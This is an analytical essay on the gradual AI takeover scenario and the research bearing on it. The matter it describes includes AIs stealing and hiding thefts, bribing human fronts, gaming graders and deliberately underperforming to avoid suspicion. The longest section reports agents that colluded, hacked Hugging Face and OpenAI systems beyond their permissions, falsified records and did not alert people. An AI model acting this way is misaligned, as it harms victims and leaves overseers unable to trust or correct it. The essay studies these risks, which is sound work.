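# Gradual AI takeover through coordination, theft and control of institutions: how to judge the scenario

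## The scenario, from a bank theft to institutions run by AI

A gradual AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems come to control companies, governments and armed forces over months or years, until people can no longer take that control back. Researchers study it as a catastrophic risk from AI, but much of their field developed around a different scenario, in which a single, extremely capable AI suddenly overpowers humanity. Experts disagree about whether either could happen.

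Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells an unusually concrete story of gradual AI takeover. He published it on his blog on 13 January 2023, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and has since joined the AI company Anthropic.

Karnofsky describes *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* as "more about visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments", and he did not offer its story as a forecast. He made it concrete on purpose, knowing that this made a match in the details very unlikely. The story assumes that developers will fairly soon build AI able to automate most of the work of science and technology. Karnofsky thought this more likely than not within the century, and gave it more than a 10% chance within about 15 years. He also assumes that such AI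 arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, because that is the easiest case to picture, an approach he calls "nearcasting". Finally, he assumes that people prepare rather little, since the story is his default picture of what happens if they give the problem little attention. A reader who expects them to give it more therefore has a reason to doubt the story from the start.

### The story, stage by stage

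The scenario opens in a world close to that of early 2023. Companies use AI for lucrative, unspectacular work, and Karnofsky's running example is customer service. Developers train the systems to imitate transcripts of successful conversations, then refine them using customers' ratings. The systems make familiar mistakes, such as giving false product information, telling people how to do something illegal, insulting them, or refusing good questions because the developers have penalised the other faults too heavily. The developers provoke the bad behaviour, penalise it and reinforce something better, and the faults become much rarer. Some observers conclude that the market ensures safety by itself, since nobody buys an unsafe product. Karnofsky accepts that, at this point, the idea of an AI plotting against humanity is silly.

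The hypothetical part then begins with AIs becoming about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They write papers on AI almost unaided and design better chips. They also help with safety research, but that work gets less money and attention and falls behind. Companies start to give AIs open-ended assignments, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones or finding a new way to make money in the markets, and they reinforce whatever looks successful to human judges. New kinds of incidents follow. Some AIs fake data to make a new algorithm look good, and engineers use it for a while before they discover that it improves nothing. Others, told to make money, steal it from people's bank accounts. Others manipulate the emotions of the people who train them to try to get better ratings, more copies of themselves, or a refusal to shut them off.

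The developers respond as before, with more training against the bad behaviour, and the incidents become rarer as far as anyone can tell. The scenario depends mostly on why this happens. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs have learned caution where the developers meant to teach honesty. An AI that once stole at every opportunity now steals only where it expects never to be caught, and it may hold off altogether until it can join with other AIs and permanently stop people from interfering. He presents the disagreement as an argument between two unnamed colleagues. One wants to build a model ten times larger, and points to a chart showing that concerning incidents fall sharply as the models grow more powerful. The other replies that cleverer and more patient AIs would produce the same chart, and mentions that after about a week of examining an AI that had stolen money, specialists could not explain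 how or why it did so. The first then turns to competition, arguing that if this company holds off, a less careful one will go ahead, and if the whole country holds off, another country will.

So deployment continues. AIs manage the finances of major companies and write their business plans. They work with politicians on new laws, run fleets of drones and develop military strategy. Other AIs have built and trained many of these systems. People have given them these roles for ordinary commercial and political reasons, and no AI has seized an institution up to this point.

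The late warning signs come next. Researchers have become better at reading what goes on inside an AI, and when they examine one at random they often find hints that it seeks as much power as it can get without detection. Other experts call the readings unreliable, or observe that plenty of people like power too and never try to conquer the world. Meanwhile three things happen in public:

- An AI steals a huge sum from a bank. It gets past the security system because AIs inside the bank have switched that system off. People suspect, and may even prove, that all these AIs had been communicating in code and meant to divide the money, each to pursue aims of its own.
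- An obscure new political party, devoted to the rights of AIs, takes complete control of a small country. Many people suspect that AIs have manipulated or bribed most of its members.
- Certain companies own vast numbers of AI servers and robot-operated factories and are building more as fast as they can. Nobody is sure what the machines are for. According to rumour the people in charge are human fronts, meaning people who formally own or run something while following an AI's instructions, in this case because of bribes or threats.

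Even within the story, the bank theft is better evidence than the party or the companies. It leaves a missing sum and a disabled system, which an investigator can examine. From outside, the party and the companies would look much like fringe politics and secretive business, which exist without AI.

Many people in the story call for an immediate halt. Others dismiss the incidents as anomalies and say that the country must stay ahead of its rivals. In any case, by the time someone has diagnosed an incident, a much improved successor has replaced the AI behind it, and AI has gained more influence over the economy.

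In the last stage, it becomes common for companies, and then countries, to be run entirely by AIs. Some AIs rule through people they have bribed or threatened. Elsewhere, robots take over a country's military equipment and enforce new laws. Karnofsky likens the result to a civilisation of two advanced species in which one holds essentially all the power. He says he does not know what the AIs would do with their position. They might eventually kill people off, as a nuisance or by accident, or people might live on under their direction with no way out.

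Karnofsky is much less certain outside the story. He writes that his case for worrying about AIs with dangerous aims is not "anywhere near watertight", and that ordinary training might produce systems that behave as people would want if they knew everything the AI knows. He also thinks events could move much faster than he describes, with fewer warnings. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gives roughly even odds that things go well even if people stay reckless.

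### What would count as a takeover

People use some important terms in this debate loosely. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An "aim" here is a state of the world towards which a system's choices and plans tend, as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate. Having an aim in this sense does not imply having feelings or consciousness.

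AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that people used to make, and that people cannot take that control back. If a firm lets an AI set its prices, that is not a takeover as long as the board can reverse the arrangement. A robbery is not a takeover either, however large the sum, because stealing money does not by itself give AI systems control over people's decisions.

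The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's ability to direct or stop them, for instance by disabling oversight or hiding what they do. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in charge, even though no AI acts against them. Karnofsky's story contains both. The thefts, bribes and concealment are active, and the mass deployment that gives them their reach is passive, or would be if the systems were harmless. The distinction matters when judging evidence because the two kinds leave different traces. For example, figures on how many firms let AI make decisions help in assessing passive loss of control, but they are almost no help in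 assessing whether any AI is working against its owners.

In a sudden takeover, a single system makes an extraordinary leap in ability, far surpassing everyone else, and acts before anyone can respond. In a gradual takeover, many systems gain power over a long period, and none of them has to be dominant. People could in principle still intervene during that period, so a gradual takeover requires them to keep deploying systems that have already misbehaved.

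Karnofsky's story combines features that scholars usually separate when they sort AI risks into sudden and gradual ones. Its AIs have their own purposes, as in the sudden kind, but there are many of them and events unfold slowly, as in the gradual kind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken economies, politics and public trust until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. The accumulative kind doesn't require any AI to have aims of its own. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, attributes sudden loss of control to one competent agent, and gradual loss of control to the unintended effects of many AIs spreading through society, with no single culprit or defining event. In Chin's example of gradual loss, AI displaces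 human labour and people lose their autonomy along with their livelihoods. Arguments that support one of these other scenarios therefore don't automatically support Karnofsky's.

### The claims a reader has to judge

Taken apart, the story rests on seven claims.

1. AIs would want to. Training would have to produce systems that steal or reach for power in pursuit of aims nobody intended, and that conceal this from the people checking them. Systems that merely blunder would cause trouble of another sort.

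2. They could work together. The bank theft depends on collusion, that is, on AI systems cooperating towards an end that the people responsible for them did not approve. The thief in the story needs help from AIs whose job is to guard the bank. Joint action by AI agents is no longer purely imaginary, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether systems with different owners and different tasks would conspire is a further question.

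3. Money would help them. Stealing a sum is the easy part to imagine. The AIs would also have to keep it from people trying to recover it, and convert it into computers, services or influence.

4. Institutions would pass to them. This might happen through human fronts, or because managers and officials delegate one decision after another for sensible reasons. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper, describes the second route as a danger in its own right, with no plotting required.

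5. Armed forces would follow. A government that still commands soldiers and police can send them to a data centre. Hard power, the ability to compel by armed force, is therefore a separate matter from running a company or drafting laws, and control of the one does not bring control of the other.

6. People would not see it in time. Karnofsky's version of this is subtler than it sounds. The people in his story see a great deal: a robbery, a captured state, alarming readings from inside the AIs themselves. They fail to agree on what it means while they can still do something about it.

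7. People could not switch them off. Someone would have to explain why cutting the power, revoking the passwords or seizing the hardware no longer works. Karnofsky's own answer leans on sheer numbers of AIs, and he took up that line of thought with Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, which concerns AIs no smarter than people.

The scenario depends on some of these claims more than others. If AIs never develop goals their developers did not intend, the active story fails and only the passive one remains. If AIs cannot use stolen money, much less changes, because an AI that people have already put in charge of a company can spend the company's money. If the last claim is false, there is no takeover, because people can repair the damage, though at great expense.

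Bengio and colleagues make a similar division. For severe loss of control, they argue, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access from there, and what its operators permit it to do. In February 2026 they judged that the capabilities fell short. Such judgments go out of date quickly in this field, but the division should stay useful for longer, and it helps prevent the common mistake of treating proof that an AI can do something as proof that it would.

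### A path without a decisive step

In Karnofsky's story, AIs gain control through many small steps, with no single decisive moment like the seizure of a palace in a coup. Each AI steals a little, advises a minister, or takes over one more function from a government department. Any one of these steps could fail and the rest might still go on. This makes the story hard to refute, because a critic who shows that the bank theft is far-fetched has discredited one example but not the broader account of a gradual takeover.

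Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about stories of sudden takeover. They are responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that engineers will get only one try, because methods tested on weak AI must work the first time on AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They describe a long continuum between powerless and all-powerful, and place Microsoft somewhere along it because it is hard to switch off but in no position to conquer the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, and that people will use the time to notice and fix faults, much as developers made each generation of language models more controllable than the last.

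This argument applies differently to a gradual takeover. Karnofsky accepts the long middle period and the patching, but he worries that patching teaches AIs to hide their misbehavior. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably count a falling number of incidents as progress, whereas Karnofsky would expect the same fall whether the AIs had become honest or merely careful. The charge of unfalsifiability is strong here. If the theory's supporters treat more incidents as evidence that AIs are dangerous and fewer as evidence that they are cunning, then incident counts cannot test the theory, and supporters should stop citing the counts when they rise.

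Other observations could test the scenario. Karnofsky compares the problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked clean for years while rivals failed their drug tests. Investigators eventually established the truth by looking into how he had operated. For AI, investigators could check whether systems behave differently when they believe they are unobserved, what researchers find inside them, and where money and computing power go. These observations take more time and resources to collect than a tally of incidents, but they can contradict the scenario as well as support it.

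Relatedly, a gradual takeover would be hard to confirm because each part of it would have an ordinary explanation. Banks suffer thefts, small countries elect odd parties, and companies build factories without disclosing their purpose. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how advanced AI might turn out badly, describes the most likely bad outcome as a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one event or cause. If that is right, even people looking back might disagree about when humans lost control. People living through it could spend years giving instructions that an AI happens to be willing to follow, and find out whether they are still in charge only when they try to overrule it.

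## Whether training would produce AI systems that steal and hide it

In Karnofsky's story, a company tells an AI to make money, and the way the company trains it leads it to steal, though no developer intends this. The company uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The AI attempts a task, and a grader, which can be a person, another AI or a program that runs tests, scores the attempt. An automatic procedure then adjusts the AI so that whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. Developers can use this method successfully without knowing how the AI gets its results.

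### How punishing theft might teach caution

Suppose the company scores its money-making AI by the profit in its account. Most of the AI's successful attempts involve sensible trades, but in one it takes money from someone else's account. A judge who sees only the balance gives that attempt a high score, and training makes similar attempts more common. Judges also mark down some true reports because they wrongly think they are false. Karnofsky argues that both kinds of error gradually train an AI to deceive the people who judge it.

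Eventually someone discovers a theft. The company penalises it, sets up simulated temptations, and penalises any theft it sees there too. But the company can only penalise the thefts it finds, and those cases fit the lesson "never steal" and the lesson "never steal where people will find out" equally well.

In an invented example, honest trading scores 4 points, an undetected theft scores 10, and a detected theft scores −20. If q is the chance of detection, theft scores better on average when 10(1 − q) − 20q > 4, which is when q is below 20%. Tripling the penalty to 60 lowers that threshold to just under 9%. Heavier penalties therefore shrink the range of detection risks at which theft scores better, but never quite eliminate it. However, training nudges a network towards behaviour that has scored well rather than solving such equations, and a flat rule against stealing may be easier to learn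 than a separate estimate of the risk in each case.

Karnofsky then supposes that some thefts come to light months later and that the company penalises those too. This gives the AI a reason to consider whether people will ever find out, rather than whether they will find out today, and so to steal only when it looks permanently safe. At the extreme, the surest protection against a late penalty is to remove the people who could impose it. That last step demands far more of the AI than the earlier ones because it requires aims that extend over years, which a trading task with quarterly results would not obviously produce.

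### Whether models learn to please the grader

Experiments now support the early part of the argument, which concerns reward-seeking. A reward-seeking AI acts to score well with whatever grades it, even when that goes against what developers or users want. This tendency is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

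Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* reports the work, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method more fully. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that favours a certain style of code and users who favour the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used the first grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The researchers made the grader and users disagree because, in preliminary trials,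 models that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, so the training had not simply made the model more impressionable.

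In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. That test is fairly close to the faked data in Karnofsky's story.

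Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. They then tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

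These results are not enough to support Karnofsky's argument. They cover a narrow set of tasks, mostly in coding, where developers train models especially heavily. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that companies normally give models before release. Most importantly, a model can seek reward without seeking power. The researchers' definition of reward seeking covers both an AI whose only aim is a high score and an AI that seeks high scores to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The AI that steals in Karnofsky's argument is mostly of the second kind. An AI of the first kind has no reason to steal unless its grader rewards theft, though Højmark and colleagues warn that it might ultimately try to seize control of the grading.

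Karnofsky argues that training AI systems on many tasks could reinforce a habit of acquiring money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any task. He compares this to evolution, which "rewarded" humans for reproducing but produced creatures that pursue status and pleasure and invented birth control. The comparison makes it plausible that training can produce goals other than the intended ones, but it doesn't show that AI systems would seek power.

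Reward-seeking also does not appear in every model. In December 2026, a blogger tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was one person's course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce reward-seeking.

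The variety of the training may matter, because a trick that exploits a flaw in one test earns points only on that test, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn points on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

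Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. If this prediction holds, it is bad news, because developers use varied training to make models versatile. But the framework concerns how traits spread, and does not show that a reward-seeking model will steal or form plans that last longer than its tasks.

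### Whether penalties teach honesty or concealment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have concluded that the model had greatly improved, like the colleague in Karnofsky's story who points to a chart of falling incidents.

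The example is limited evidence that training would produce AI systems that steal and hide it. The penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the run mainly shows what happens when developers punish disclosure, and Google cites it to explain why it does not normally do so. The model was cutting corners on tasks, which is very different from stealing. It could also stop mentioning shortcuts without planning to conceal them, since training can remove a sentence from its notes as it would any other wording. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

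Penalising the misconduct itself can go wrong in a similar way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, and deleting those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitors had missed. They tested only small models and simple monitors, but if the technique works at scale, developers will have an alternative to the repeated punishment that goes wrong in Karnofsky's story.

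At least one case looks more like deliberate concealment. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the thief in the story, the model took something it should not have had and gave up part of the gain to avoid discovery. However, the gain was only a score on one task, and the motive is known because the model wrote it down.

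Whether such habits spread depends on what else developers reward. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. OpenAI has since found that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction also improved their behaviour on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on a small open model but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

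Karnofsky concedes that his argument is far from watertight and adds that the details of training could be crucial, including how well developers avoid errors in their feedback. Experiments so far support this view, since reinforcement learning has produced both promise-breaking and broader honesty.

### Two problems with testing

Karnofsky calls one difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist whose doping was established only years after his last win. If an AI causes fewer incidents after retraining, Karnofsky writes, it may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when people would catch it, so that it now deceives them only when that is safe. He thinks this last result could be useful if auditors made detection likely across much of the economy.

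Developers can also miss misconduct because they never tested for it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A badly misaligned model can therefore pass its audits, but these models weren't necessarily hiding anything, because the auditors may not have put them in the relevant situation.

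Researchers can look for evidence beyond a model's good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training, partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They saw OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identify a conflict between grader and user as a test and write its code the user's way. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such awareness isn't misconduct, but the Armstrong problem calls for this sort of monitor, which can detect what a model leaves unsaid.

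Karnofsky's other difficulty is named after King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two daughters because they flatter him, and learns what they think of him once they have it. Developers test an AI while they can still retrain or delete it, but they want to know how it will behave when they can't, and they have no clean way to test that. A good AI would pass every earlier test, and so would one that behaves well while it waits for its chance. If a model seeks reward and behaves well because it is being graded, its good behaviour in tests also gives little indication of what it will do when it isn't.

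The problem is somewhat milder in a gradual takeover. King Lear handed over everything at once, but companies and governments can extend an AI's authority a little at a time and watch how it uses each extension. This should expose an AI that is impatient or misjudges its chances of success, but not one that treats each extension as another test.

Better tests of current models also can't settle how the next generation will behave. Apollo Research says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it now gives such tests second priority, behind research into whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.

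### When an attempt would pay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed when an AI with dangerous aims would have a reason to act on them, concentrating on an attempt to take over the world. The AI must be able to plan, carry out its plans consistently, and consider takeover as an option. Its aims must concern outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI that aims only to deliver coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes longer. Finally, the attempt has to look better to the AI than the alternatives.

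That comparison depends on how content the AI would be without a takeover, how much more it would gain from a successful one, how strongly it objects to the necessary means, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is. A simple version fits in one line. Let B be the value to the AI of its best peaceful alternative, S the value of success after subtracting any objection to the means, F the value of failure, and p the chance of success. An AI that weighs expected value makes the attempt only if

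p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 50. Trying is then its better option only if its chance of success is above 50%. If developers raise the value of the peaceful alternative to 90, the chance must be above 90%. If the alternative stays at 50 but failure is worth −100, the chance must be above 75%.

Carlsmith uses this kind of reasoning to criticise the classic argument for AI takeover, which relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many routes. For such an AI, p is close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly matter and a slight preference for power is enough to motivate an attempt. An AI that objects to one route can also choose another. If success is much less certain, developers may not need to get an AI's motives exactly right, because a moderate aversion to lying or to hurting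 people might be enough to stop it from trying.

This is reassuring about the early stages of a gradual takeover, when no AI could expect to win. But Carlsmith's framework also applies to smaller attempts to gain power, such as gathering resources, and he notes that a takeover might begin with AIs that seek only a little more money or freedom. Because a small theft can have a high chance of success, and failure may bring nothing worse than retraining, an AI could have reason to steal long before it has reason to rebel.

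One reader objected to the wider worry by pointing out that violent takeovers are rare even though people don't fully share one another's values. The inequality suggests that this is because most people have tolerable lives and would almost certainly fail if they attempted a takeover. But AIs' odds of success could improve with each new responsibility they receive.

### Objections from Karnofsky's readers

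One reader of Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* objected to its example of a money-making AI. The reader argued that a firm trying to profit from the stock market needs a model that predicts prices and a program that places trades, and has no reason to give either of them the ability to hack. The reader added that nobody needs to let an AI report its own results when an ordinary program can run the tests and insert the real figures. Another reader replied that ChatGPT already served as a coding assistant, a therapist and a narrator of role-play, although each user needed only a fraction of its abilities. Companies have since continued to build general-purpose models, which weakens the objection as a prediction. It is still sound advice, particularly about not letting an AI report its own results.

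The reader also proposed separating planning from action. If an AI suggests robbing an account, its user can reject the plan and ask for a legal one. Karnofsky saw some hope in this, but feared that it would always be slower and more complicated than giving an AI a browser and letting it do the job. The extra checks are worth the trouble while AIs are unreliable, but as AIs improve, people see fewer failures and are constantly tempted to drop the checks. The reader doubted that people would be so careless, since firms face legal liability, software can log every action, and a robbed bank will notice the missing money. Karnofsky answered that employees cut corners and officials plot coups without anyone noticing in time. The reader's argument is stronger for large thefts, because the victims have every reason to investigate, while Karnofsky's is stronger for faked results, which may have no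 obvious victim.

The most important disagreement was about scheming. The reader imagined an AI that designs websites and makes pages that display badly on large screens. If the judges all have ordinary screens, they will reward the faulty pages, and the AI will keep producing them. But it will not know that the judges missed something or try to keep them from finding out. Someone plotting a coup has to understand what others have missed and how to keep it hidden. The reader thought that such foresight would not arise by accident from the kind of feedback then in use. Karnofsky replied that developers would push AIs towards more ambitious tasks, where awareness of their own situation is useful, and that methods would change.

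The evidence on awareness now supports Karnofsky's view more than it did. The late version of o3 distinguished between what its grader rewarded and what its developers wanted, and acted on the difference, though nobody had set out to teach it to. The evidence on foresight is weaker. In the Mythos case, a model gave up part of its score on a single task to avoid suspicion, but the AI in Karnofsky's scenario would have to forgo gains across many tasks, perhaps for years, in the expectation of a larger one.

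## Whether separate AI systems would work together against instructions

An AI that steals only when it expects nobody to notice will find few chances in a bank guarded by other AIs. In Karnofsky's story the guards join in, which would be difficult. The thief and the guards work for different employers and have opposing tasks, so they must first find each other and discover that they would rather cooperate. Each must then trust that the other is neither loyal to its owner nor a trap set by people, and all of them must keep quiet afterwards.

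How plausible it is that separate AIs would work together against instructions depends on how they are related. They might be copies of one model, which share all their training and tend to react alike, or different models from one company, which share some of it. They might also come from rival developers. Knowing who uses each AI isn't enough to tell how they are related, because a bank and a thief can both be customers of the same developer.

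*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways interactions among many AIs can go wrong: miscoordination, where AIs with the same aims fail to cooperate; conflict, where AIs with different aims fail to cooperate; and collusion. Developers who train AIs to cooperate better, in order to prevent miscoordination and conflict, may also make them better at colluding. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

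### The Hugging Face incident

There are two detailed accounts of the incident. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could decide what safeguards they needed before release. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its commercial products. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet.

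ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give enough access to reach the data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the later attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

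The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They could have had full marks within hours, but they kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the answer. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for surveillance footage that could expose them.

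The agents organised themselves to some extent. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited volunteers. Others looked after shared resources, or told everyone to wait while one of them finished a delicate step. But cooperation often broke down. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another complained that other agents ignored requests to pause.

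Some agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. Many of these volunteers believed they would fail anyway because they had already seen an illegitimate answer. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. Another backed out after judging that the risk outweighed the benefit. Wijk and colleagues found very little explicit trading of favours and did not notice agents leaving the work to others while enjoying the results.

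The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the grader. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and early the next morning agents gained access to data on the site's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some private data.

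An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gives some idea of their motives. Most agents had several. The analysis classified 97 as hoping to learn about the grader or gain access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. It also found that 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

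Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### The events of 19 July

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers. On 19 July, agents in one test run gained full control of a machine in its research systems. In a separate run that day, copies of a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. This model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, but its later training was different. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the second run.

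The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and credentials for several internal systems. They also took over part of the test they were supposed to be taking, and one retrieved the test's hidden data three minutes before OpenAI's staff began shutting the runs down. An automatic alert had flagged the agents about five and a half hours earlier. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

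The second run was hardly a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, because the older and newer agents didn't need to agree on anything. For a gradual takeover, this may matter more than a conspiracy would. AIs that never run at the same time can still build on one another's work, and withdrawing a misbehaving model does not remove what it left behind. Deleting the messages may not stop agents from sending more, either. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service that hosted it. Two days later, agents created a new one. OpenAI notes that the model running these agents had been in training while the earlier board existed.

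### Why no agent told a person

Human conspiracies often fail because someone talks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected AI conspiracies to fail the same way, since a single informer could bring down the scheme. He withdrew this objection in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the incident.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that it was not their task. Others thought there was nobody to tell, although agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

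If 1,200 agents were independent, it would be surprising for all of them to stay silent. Even if each had only a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so is 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about six in a million. Complete silence would suggest that each had less than about a 1-in-400 chance of speaking up. But copies of one model are not independent. If one copy lacks any inclination to report, the others probably lack it too, so their silence is much weaker evidence than silence from 1,200 independent agents. This similarity could also help, because if developers could give a model even a modest inclination to report, a large group of its copies would almost certainly include one that did.

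Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that decided it should not join. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent asked the board whether it could politely email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering. These objections changed some tactics but did not stop the attack. An agent that refuses to help with an attack might still not warn the people it works for.

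The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They often reasoned about automated security checks and tried to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the grader, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. Their silence therefore looks more like indifference than secrecy, whereas the bank theft would have to stay secret at least until the money was gone.

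### How far to trust the account

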